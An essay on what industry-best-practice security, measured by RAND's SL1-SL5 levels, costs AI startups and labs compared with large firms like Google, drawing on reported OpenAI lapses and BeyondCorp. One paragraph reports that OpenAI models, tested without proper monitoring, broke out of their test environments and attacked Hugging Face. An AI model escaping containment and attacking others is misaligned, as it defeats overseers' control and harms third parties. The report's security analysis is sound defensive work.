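# The cost and feasibility of industry-best-practice security for AI startups and large technology firms

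## What industry best practice asks for, and the levels above it

Criminals, competitors and foreign governments would like to steal from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The most valuable target is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it can do. Other targets are the code that trains and runs the models and the unpublished research ideas that employees know. Security specialists largely agree on a standard set of practices for protecting such property, but young AI companies rarely carry out all of them.

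That needs explaining, because few of the measures are unusual. Some argue that the companies could afford the basics but put their effort elsewhere. Others argue that a young firm cannot match an older one's security, and perhaps need not. The answer also depends heavily on what "the whole set" includes and how much harder the levels above it are to reach.

### What a thief gets

Most of the money goes into training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which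 the weights may reveal. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict what the copy does. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Code matters partly because it contains the training recipe and partly because some of it has access to the weights. An intruder who can edit code with that access may be able to steal the weights without defeating any other defense. The intruder could also sabotage a model, for example by secretly changing how it behaves, but RAND's report covers only the theft of weights.

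Research ideas are also valuable to thieves, and they are far harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, notes that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas a good idea may fit into a few sentences. Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 report said that the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

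### Three kinds of company

The phrase "young AI company" can mean a small startup, with tens to a few hundred people and few or no full-time security staff, or a well-funded laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with thousands of employees and large revenue. Both differ from large technology firms such as Google and Microsoft, which have had their own data centres and mature security organizations for many years. An excuse that holds for a startup of forty people may not hold for OpenAI, so any claim about what "AI companies" can manage needs to specify which kind.

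Companies of very different sizes have publicly promised to secure their model weights. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and all but the South Korean internet company Naver covered the security of model weights in theirs. The eleven that did included the startup Magic as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But promises are easy to make, and METR's count leaves out the many startups that never published a policy.

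RAND argues that small and mid-sized organizations are probably better off relying on large, trusted security platforms, because a system they build themselves is more likely to introduce new vulnerabilities than to fix existing ones. In-house tools become worthwhile for extremely well-resourced organizations with higher security needs.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND's framework begins with a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways someone could gain access to the weights. They fall into nine categories and range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in and a military takeover of the building. Attackers have used nearly all of them, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

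RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the staff, time, money and head start behind a single operation. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can likely stop attacks of that class.

| Attacker class | Staff and time | Budget | Head start | Level that should stop it |
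|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; the insider has real access | SL3 |
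| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

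The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a company moving from SL2 to SL3 is preparing for a very different opponent. The opponent at SL2 is only one competent person with a few weeks and $10,000 to spend.

RAND asked experts how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with SL1 protections. They answered on a scale from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). According to the report's press release (RAND 2024), an amateur might score a 1 at finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that a model runs on, and the most capable state a 5.

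A measure against a given attack method then goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that method. For bribery, amateurs and lone professionals score 1, crime syndicates score 4, and the two classes of state attacker score 4 and 5, so defences begin at SL3. RAND adjusted the result in several rounds of consultation, so the levels do not follow from the scores alone.

All this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The experts then debated the scores in person at workshops. Most of them commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a true average. RAND did not test whether a company at SL2 actually repels the attackers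 that level is meant to stop. Still, better-placed experts would be hard to find, and their views on ordinary digital attacks varied relatively little.

RAND also stresses that the levels are benchmarks for calibration and "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that lacks one item has not necessarily failed a level, because its security team may meet the same goal in another way. But the benchmark can help identify a company that repeatedly falls short of what experts expect at that level.

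### Security level 2, measure by measure

"Industry best practice" corresponds roughly to SL2, which RAND describes as mainly the fundamentals and the latest best practices, applied across the whole organization. SL2 includes everything in SL1, much of which a company gets by using modern cloud services with sensible settings: two-factor login, antivirus software, limits on who can open what, and a record of who opened the weights. At SL1, one person can be the entire security team, and RAND considers an SL1 system reliable against only the most trivial attackers.

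At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops. It encrypts them with 256-bit keys, holds the keys in a dedicated management system, and sends no unencrypted weights over public channels. The data centre must have guards, a requirement that any company renting from a standard cloud provider meets automatically. RAND's guidance on extra copies is slightly inconsistent. Its summary of SL2 describes gathering all copies on a few monitored systems as critical, but its detailed list allows researchers to make extra copies inside the company network and requires central storage only at SL3. Even under the detailed list, the company must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly.

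SL2 also has stricter login rules than SL1, which accepts a password plus a code from a text message or an app. Under SL2, employees need a hardware security key, a small physical device, for any direct contact with the weights, with code that can access them or with settings that affect security. They must use the key every time, or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. Someone who tricks an employee into revealing a password still lacks the key. The company records each of these interactions in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

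Passwords should have at least 60 bits of entropy, which means about a billion billion equally likely possibilities. Security staff track what each person, device and program can access, and regularly remove permissions that are no longer needed. This follows the principle of least privilege, which says that nobody should have more access than their job requires. RAND also asks for "zero trust", an approach in which the network keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside. SL2 calls for the second-lowest of the four stages in a zero-trust model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

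Industry best practice also sets deadlines for patching, which means installing software updates that fix known security flaws. Personal devices must be patched within seven days and production systems, the ones that customers depend on, within 21. A machine that misses its deadline loses access. SL1 allows two weeks, or a month in difficult cases, while SL3 shortens the deadline for critical updates to two days on personal devices and seven in production. The deadlines are short because attackers can read about a flaw as soon as the software's maker announces the fix. The breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a patch had been available for more than two years.

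The technical list also requires security staff to see every device on the network, encrypt every company disk, filter email, watch for changes in critical settings and keep guests on a separate network. Employees must be able to report a lost laptop easily and without blame, so that someone can disable it remotely. Programmers follow the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST also publishes SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which newer AI security standards adapt. Two measures are specific to AI: adding secret text before each user's prompt, and training the model on examples of known attacks. RAND regards both as less reliable than the conventional measures.

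Best practice asks every employee to take periodic security training. They learn, among other things, never to plug in an unfamiliar cable, because a cable sold for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The security team sends colleagues fake phishing messages that try to trick them into giving up passwords, and trains those who fall for them. Offices have cameras, alarms and guards, and staff shred work papers. Remote workers may not use work devices for private purposes or connect through unprotected Wi-Fi. Managers should publicly support these measures.

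A company is also exposed to its suppliers' weaknesses. At SL2, the security team reviews every new vendor and holds it to the company's own requirements. RAND's examples include the attack on the American retailer Target, which drew attention to the danger of remote access to heating and ventilation systems. An accredited third party must also carry out a penetration test (an attack made with the owner's permission) before the company may consider its system secure. A bug bounty programme pays independent researchers to find and report flaws.

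A qualified team must be on call at all hours to respond to security incidents, with a budget and a plan. The team may be external, which matters to a startup that can't staff a night shift. The company reports severe breaches to law enforcement.

These measures are meant to protect model weights. To protect research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add four more at the same level: sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, exit procedures for departing employees, central management of phones and laptops, and a ban on sending sensitive ideas over insecure channels. The first is a mild form of compartmentalization, which limits each employee's access to the projects they work on. Compartmentalization is informal at level 2, but at level 3 the compartments are separate and technically enforced.

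### Why one gap can undo the rest

RAND points out that different kinds of attack can serve as independent paths to the same weights, so extra spending against one does not make up for neglect of another. A company with hardware keys, good logs and prompt patching can still lose its model because somebody left a second copy on a server without those protections. Such failures don't require a clever attacker, and they can happen even at firms with ample security staff. RAND's list of real cases includes the accidental exposure of 38 terabytes of confidential data by AI researchers at Microsoft.

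Small security gaps add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 5 percent chance of leaving a usable opening in each of RAND's nine categories of attack, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one opening is then 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. Real gaps are not independent, and a single opening seldom leads all the way to the weights, because attackers usually have to combine several methods. Still, the accumulation of small gaps partly explains why SL2 is demanding even though most of its list is common sense. Doing nine-tenths of the list may stop most intruders, but it does not amount to nine-tenths of SL2, because the definition requires these measures "across the board."

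A report that laboratories lack recommended security measures does not necessarily mean that they lack the basic ones. In its 2024 press release, RAND named seven measures that frontier laboratories should put first, said that none was in wide use, and judged all of them feasible within a year. The seven include insider threat programmes, which first appear at SL3, and confidential computing, which appears at SL4. In the full report, RAND says many organizations had already put many of the lower-level measures in place.

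Even a complete SL2 does not, by design, cover insider threats, which include employees who steal or sabotage and attackers who have taken over an employee's account. RAND calls these threats one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. The omission follows from the scoring rule, since the lone professional of OC2 is unlikely to be able to bribe or blackmail anyone. In practice, a company at SL2 gives its full development team access to the sensitive assets and relies on their honesty. The omission matters even more for research ideas. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, which covers bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk drawn out of employees, as the highest-priority threat.

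### The industry's own list

The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, draws on its members' published material and on talks with their security experts. Much of it matches SL2: least privilege, zero trust, phishing-resistant login, encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, patching, penetration tests, bug bounties and incident response plans. Two groups with different interests recommend much the same core practices, which supports the claim that the basics are not in dispute.

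The brief recommends stronger protection against insiders than SL2 includes. It calls for insider-threat detection programmes, with tools that monitor user behaviour and flag anomalies. It also recommends "quorum-based" access, which requires two or more administrators to cooperate on a critical task, and separation of duties, so that no single person or team can carry out an operation that affects the whole system. RAND places similar measures at SL3. The industry itself therefore treats protection against insiders as foundational, and a company that stops at SL2 does less than its peers recommend.

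The brief is looser than SL2 on everything an outsider could check. It has no patching deadlines, no levels, no named class of attacker and no requirement that weights stay off laptops. It recommends bug bounties "when appropriate", and the Frontier Model Forum adds that its recommendations may not suit every firm in every situation. A company could take six months to install an update and still say truthfully that it practises patch management. The brief is therefore a fair guide to what the companies consider good practice, but a poor way to check whether they follow it. SL2 is better for checking because it states requirements in days and bits.

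### Above best practice

SL3 should stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. It relies mainly on shrinking the attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could try to get in. The weights sit in a few central locations, and even authorized staff reach them only through restricted software that makes copying difficult. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code (multiparty authorization), and the company screens its employees and runs an insider threat programme. One option RAND suggests would let a researcher take only a gigabyte of output a month from the machines that hold the weights. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 80 years.

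SL4 is meant to defend against the standard operations of leading intelligence services, which the most capable states can mount more than a hundred times a year. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so physical components have to limit how fast data can leave. RAND also calls for confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it while it is in use. In mid-2024, RAND judged this technique promising but not ready for production.

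SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Outside production use, the weights stay on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over details at SL3. They differed more widely at SL4 and SL5, where some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everybody and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The sharpest disagreements were about measures that slow research or make it harder for colleagues to work together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same disagreement in their study of research ideas. Neither side generally denied the need for strong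 security or its drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the drawbacks.

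## The view that the basics are affordable and companies choose to skip them

Most of the measures on the SL2 list are settings (such as requiring a hardware key at login), written rules (such as shredding work papers) or products a company can buy (such as email filters). RAND (2024) observes that companies at the lowest level can readily improve their security by choosing stricter configurations and policies. This suggests that a company without such measures has decided, openly or by default, to spend its effort elsewhere.

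The additions that protect research ideas look just as ordinary. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for a list of approved browser extensions, a filter that blocks lookups of known malicious web addresses, and a ban on putting access keys in code that runs on customers' devices. They describe the operational burden of levels 1 and 2 as minimal and expect that most organizations with sensitive AI techniques could adopt these measures quickly.

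RAND was also fairly optimistic about harder measures, though its full report is more cautious than the press release. The report judged most, but not all, of its urgent recommendations feasible within about a year "given prioritization", and warned that confidential computing would be harder than the rest. That condition implies that the main obstacle in 2024 was where the companies put their effort. Several of these recommendations belong to SL3 or SL4, so a laboratory that could manage them in a year should have found passwords and patches easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less encouraging about cost, predicting that closing the gaps in model-weight security would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, although some improvements could come relatively quickly.

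OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to spend heavily on security. Each now has revenue in the tens of billions of dollars a year, and a hypothetical security budget of $100 million would be 0.5% of $20 billion. Yet in 2026 two small security firms said they had broken into the companies' internal systems, Hacktron at OpenAI and Cathedral Systems at Anthropic. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation for the reported break-ins, though it may well be for weak security at a startup of forty people.

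### What OpenAI's employees told Reuters

The most detailed evidence about priorities comes from a Reuters investigation published in November 2026, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and so invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

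The most concrete complaint was about OpenAI's "monorepo", a single shared repository that held most of its code. Anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. The repository's complexity may once have put thieves off, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. Both accounts can be true, since "much of" the most sensitive work is not all of it, and code can reveal research ideas even when the weights are stored elsewhere.

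OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack. Some employees worried that a motivated intruder could find crucial information there. OpenAI said it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five people agreed.

Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes (closed test environments) where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute the earlier lack of regular reviews. It said it now conducts them and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024.

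The investigation followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI said its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". Even if the charge is true, it only weakly supports the view that OpenAI skipped the basics, because the basic measures in SL2 do not cover insiders.

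### The 2023 intrusion and the memo to the board

An older breach at OpenAI bears more directly on basic security. The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that someone got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. OpenAI later told Reuters that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. It also told Jackson (2024), for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*,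 that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

If the executives were right about the culprit, the hacker was roughly the kind of attacker that SL2 should stop. OpenAI's defence also partly supports the critics' argument. According to Reuters, the hacker took details about GPT-4, so those details were in channels that every employee could read. Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it is one of the cheap measures in SL2. Reporting a severe breach to law enforcement costs even less, although whether this breach was severe is debatable. Neither news organization explains how the hacker got in, so it is unclear which safeguard failed or how hard it would have been to fix.

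In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He was concerned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. He later said that OpenAI had fired him in spring 2024 for leaking other information, and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disputes his description of its security. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* also quotes the company as saying that it had dealt with the intrusion and informed the board before he joined. This fits Reuters' order of events if he joined after the intrusion and later wrote about the wider danger, but the board would then have already known about the incident when it read his memo.

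### Evidence about motive

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, claims that AI leaders deliberately choose speed over security, which gaps and ignored warnings alone do not prove. He wrote on X that with competition so tense, they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and that moving fast matters more to them than being secure even from the country's greatest adversaries. This is one former employee's reading of other people's motives. OpenAI's general answer, that it invests heavily in security, does not address the trade-off he describes.

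The New York Times, in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (2026), reported on emails in which two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes any security concern seriously, but he also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The dispute was about containing models rather than keeping thieves out, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, if the account is right, executives put a release date ahead of a security request.

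OpenAI's behaviour under scrutiny also suggests that it could have done more. According to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) dates the company's announcement of a further "security sprint" to 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment and the day before it published its report. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to the announcement reprinted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. A company of this size could have offered such a trivial sum earlier.

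### Why a rational manager might still refuse

A manager can skip security measures without being careless. A breach may never happen, and if it does, other people bear part of the harm, such as users whose chats leak or the victims of someone who runs a stolen model without its safeguards. But if security work takes a month, the company is certain to lose that month to its rivals, and it bears that loss itself.

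Past experience gives managers little reason to worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025; the cases that RAND counts were leaks. For businesses in general, Romanosky's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (RAND, 2016) put the cost of a cyber incident at about 0.4 percent of a firm's revenue, against perhaps 5 percent lost to fraud. He concluded that businesses "lack a strong incentive" to invest more in data security. His figures are a decade old and mostly cover ordinary companies, which rarely lose their main product in a breach.

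This example of the incentives uses invented numbers. Suppose a laboratory has a 10 percent chance of a serious theft in the coming year, and a security programme would cut that to 4 percent. The programme would cost $50 million and delay the next model by a month, losing the company $400 million in sales. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion.

| Invented example | Company's own account | Company and everyone else |
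|---|---|---|
| Loss if a theft happens | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Expected loss avoided (6 percent of that) | $120 million | $720 million |
| Cost of the programme | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of a month's delay | $400 million | $400 million at most |
| Net result | −$330 million | At least +$270 million |

The company rejects the programme, although the world as a whole would be better off with it. The delay costs the world "at most" $400 million because many of the lost sales go to a rival. The assumptions are also fairly favourable to security. If this company had revenue of $20 billion, a theft would cost it 10 percent of a year's revenue, or 25 times the share Romanosky found.

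The money spent on the programme hardly matters here. Without any delay, the company would gain $70 million and should go ahead. It would accept a delay of up to about five days, after which lost sales would exceed the gain.

That is a problem for this explanation of missing basics. If levels 1 and 2 impose a minimal burden, the delay should be small and even a selfish company should adopt the measures. The explanation works better for level 3, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints on how people work. A rich laboratory may lack the basics because its managers underestimate the danger, which is easy to do when they notice every missed release date and never see the thefts that security prevented. Or the basics may take more of its engineers' time than one would expect from the price of each item.

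### Buying a measure and applying it everywhere

There is good reason to believe the second explanation. RAND's most important concern at SL2 is that no "blind spots" remain, which is a different task from buying the products on the list. A company can finish the first version of an insider threat programme, but keeping every laptop patched and every permission current is continuous work. This weakens the inference from RAND's one-year estimate, because a company might complete several advanced projects and still have a forgotten old server.

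Organizations of all sorts leave known security flaws unfixed even when the fix costs almost nothing. Between 2015 and 2018, the SamSam ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, attacked computers through flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2012. Its creators had reportedly made $5.9 million from it by 2018. When RAND wrote its report, automated scans were finding known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40 percent of websites. Few of those websites belonged to companies racing to build AI, so competition between laboratories can't be the only reason people neglect cheap measures.

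Fast growth makes security harder. *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*, a Particle.news summary of a former engineer's blog post and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 employees in a year, which overwhelmed its existing processes. It also reports that staff could start projects on their own, which produced several code libraries for the same purpose. If nobody left, two-thirds of the employees at the end of that year were new. If each of the 3,000 had access to 20 internal systems, the security team would have 60,000 permissions to manage. Getting 99.9 percent of them right would still leave 60 mistakes, and more could appear whenever somebody changed teams.

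"Share sensitive work only with those who need it" is an easy rule to write down, but applying it to the monorepo means separating years of tangled code while thousands of people are using it. That is probably a large engineering job, and some of those people will resent it. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract employees and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. So the companies allowed wide access partly by choice.

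Even a measure that a company already has may work badly. OpenAI runs a bug bounty programme, as SL2 requires. But Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, told The New York Times that his team's report of a serious flaw went unaddressed there until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500. The company says it acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. On Wardle's account, it lacked somebody to read the report promptly and pass it to the right engineers.

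Growth is only a partial excuse, however, because OpenAI chose to grow that fast. A company that can hire 2,000 people in a year can hire more security engineers, and it can delay some projects until its access rules catch up. The shortfall at well-funded laboratories therefore does look largely like a matter of priority. To fix it, they would mostly have to give up engineers' time and managers' attention, and a small startup has much less of either to spare.

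## The view that young companies cannot, or need not, match large firms

Some security work costs about the same at a small company as at a large one. Both need someone to choose a login system, write the access rules and respond to alarms at any hour. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Five people hired for this would be 12.5% of the staff at a 40-person startup, but only 0.025% at a firm of 20,000.

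A large firm also gets more use out of the same security work, because one login system can protect its email, its advertising business and its AI laboratory. It has had years to learn which laptops it owns and what normal activity on its network looks like, and it needs to know both of these things to spot an intruder. A startup does all this for the first time, often while trying to finish its first product.

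Experienced people are scarce too. RAND says an SL3 security team needs concrete experience with "advanced persistent threats", skilled attackers, often states, who may stay hidden in a network for years. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, says the company has one team that works against government-backed attackers and another, Project Zero, that looks for unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software. A startup can't employ teams like these. But RAND first lists this kind of experience at SL3, so a shortage of these specialists does not explain why a company lacks SL2.

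Some security work does not get cheaper as a firm grows. A large firm has more laptops to patch, more permissions to review, more old software and more people who might click on a malicious link. Google's rebuilding of its own network shows that a large firm can take on major security projects, but that its size and age slow them down.

### Google after Aurora

In late 2009, attackers broke into Google and stole intellectual property in an operation called Aurora, which Walker links to the Chinese government. They got in through targeted phishing, according to RAND. Google was then eleven years old, about the age of OpenAI in 2026. Walker describes security at the time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle", meaning that the outer defenses were strong but anyone who got past them had wide access.

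Google decided to stop trusting its internal network. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives the three principles of the new design: the network a person connects from does not determine what they can open, access depends on what the company knows about the person and the device, and the system checks and encrypts every request.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes several connected systems that Google had to build to apply these principles. An inventory continuously collects information about every known device, and another program uses it to infer how much to trust each one. A central service then considers the user, the device and the resource requested, and grants or denies access. Gateways in front of the company's applications enforce the decision. An employee with an unpatched laptop might be able to read the lunch menu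 but not the source code.

Google began its move to BeyondCorp in 2010, a "massive project" according to Saltonstall (2017) in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, explain how Google moved its staff without stopping their work. The company first gave every device a certificate, a digital proof of identity, and set up the network to require it. That took years, and it was several more before Google could use its device inventory to decide which network a device should join.

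Meanwhile, engineers put a simulator on employees' computers that recorded the traffic the new network would have blocked, while the computers stayed on the old one. If the simulator found nothing to block, the computer could move. Otherwise Google first had to fix or replace the program responsible. Once this process ran automatically, more than half of the company's computers moved within a year.

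The rest took much longer. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that some programs could not work with the new system, including ones that Google needed for its finances and the physical security of its buildings. Google let their users stay on the old network temporarily, but these exceptions lasted much longer than planned. Managers lost interest after the early success, the remaining work was underfunded, and the team switched off the data system it had used to find incompatible programs. The number of people with exceptions grew.

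In June 2023, more than thirteen years after Aurora, Google still had to replace some uses of its virtual private network (VPN), which lets a remote computer connect as though it were inside the company's network. Google was not unusually slow. The Berkman Klein Center's *9 Years After* (2019) reports that Andy Ellis, who led similar work elsewhere, said it had taken nine years.

A startup with one security engineer can skip much of the work that took Google more than a decade if it never builds a trusted internal network. Google spent much of that time moving people off a network they already relied on. Gonçalves and colleagues draw the lesson that when a network gives broad access, systems and users will come to depend on it. The startup also doesn't have to build everything Google built, because RAND reserves the highest stage of zero trust for SL4.

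OpenAI and Anthropic are in a more awkward position, because many of their employees are already used to wide access. The companies may need years to remove it, as Google did. That is a fair reason for slow progress, but they should not delay starting, because every new project that relies on open access adds to the work.

Google's experience also suggests that size isn't enough. Google had the money and the engineers, but the work still stalled when managers stopped supporting it. Peck and colleagues write that an organization of any size can adopt their lessons if its leaders firmly support the effort, though they have some incentive to say so because Google sells products based on the programme. They also roughly estimate that the time employees saved by no longer needing a VPN was worth more than the whole project cost.

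### Growth and academic habits

A young company makes changes faster than its security staff can check them. Suppose a startup adopts two new outside services a week, and its only security employee needs three working days to do the review SL2 requires for each one. Each five-day week then brings six days of reviews, so after fifty weeks the employee is ten weeks behind, even if they do nothing else. The startup can adopt fewer tools, which its engineers will resent, or do quicker reviews and miss more problems.

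New employees create similar work. Google has automated much of it. *BeyondCorp 5* (2017), another of its papers, describes how the company prepares new employees' devices so that they count as trusted from the first login. In a startup, somebody may set up each laptop by hand and forget a step. Still, a company that hires ten people a year can manage with a checklist, so this excuse is strongest for the fastest-growing companies, which usually have the most money.

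AI research also inherited habits from universities, where researchers build careers by publishing early and talking freely about their work. Some of this openness is practical because, as RAND notes, many people need to know a model's architecture, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers who make the model run efficiently. A company that restricts such knowledge may slow its own work. Large firms have the same difficulty. According to The Washington Times (2024), Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published research because it worried about how China would use the work.

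In the same article, Edouard Harris, technology chief of Gladstone AI, said that security was "far lower" at smaller laboratories that were not "hyperscalers", the very large cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft. Gladstone, which advises US federal agencies, had talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories as part of an investigation coordinated with the State Department.

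This was a judgement from June 2024, and outsiders can't check it. Gladstone AI did not say which laboratory had which problem, because it wanted to protect its sources, and it gave the newspaper no measurements. The State Department said that the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. It is unclear whether Harris counted OpenAI and Anthropic among the smaller laboratories. Since Gladstone AI also criticized the leading laboratories, "far lower" doesn't imply that the large companies were doing well.

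One of the firm's examples is weaker than it sounds. Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, complained that employees worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks, but Google rebuilt its network partly so that people could work from coffee shops. The danger depends on whether the company checks the laptop, encrypts its connection and keeps the model weights off it. RAND is stricter than Google, because its SL2 bans connecting through unprotected Wi-Fi.

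In another of its examples, a more worrying one, an insider described a security official who was not concerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. This assumes that a thief would publish the stolen work. A startup far smaller than Google could correct such a mistake with a few days of advice from an outsider who has thought about what a spy would do.

### What a startup can rent

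Large firms spread the cost of security over many products, and security vendors spread it over many customers. A startup can therefore get some of the benefits of size by renting security products from vendors. This is one good reason to follow RAND's advice to rely on established platforms. For login systems, RAND recommends that companies near SL1 or SL2 use existing products unmodified. From SL3 upwards, it favours in-house work that builds on such products.

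A startup can even rent a version of the access system Google built after Aurora, which Google Cloud introduced as BeyondCorp Enterprise in January 2021. The buyer still has to supply accurate records of its employees and devices, because, as Tishbi and colleagues warn, bad data leads to wrong access decisions. A startup with forty laptops could clean up its records in an afternoon, while Google had to do so for a huge workforce.

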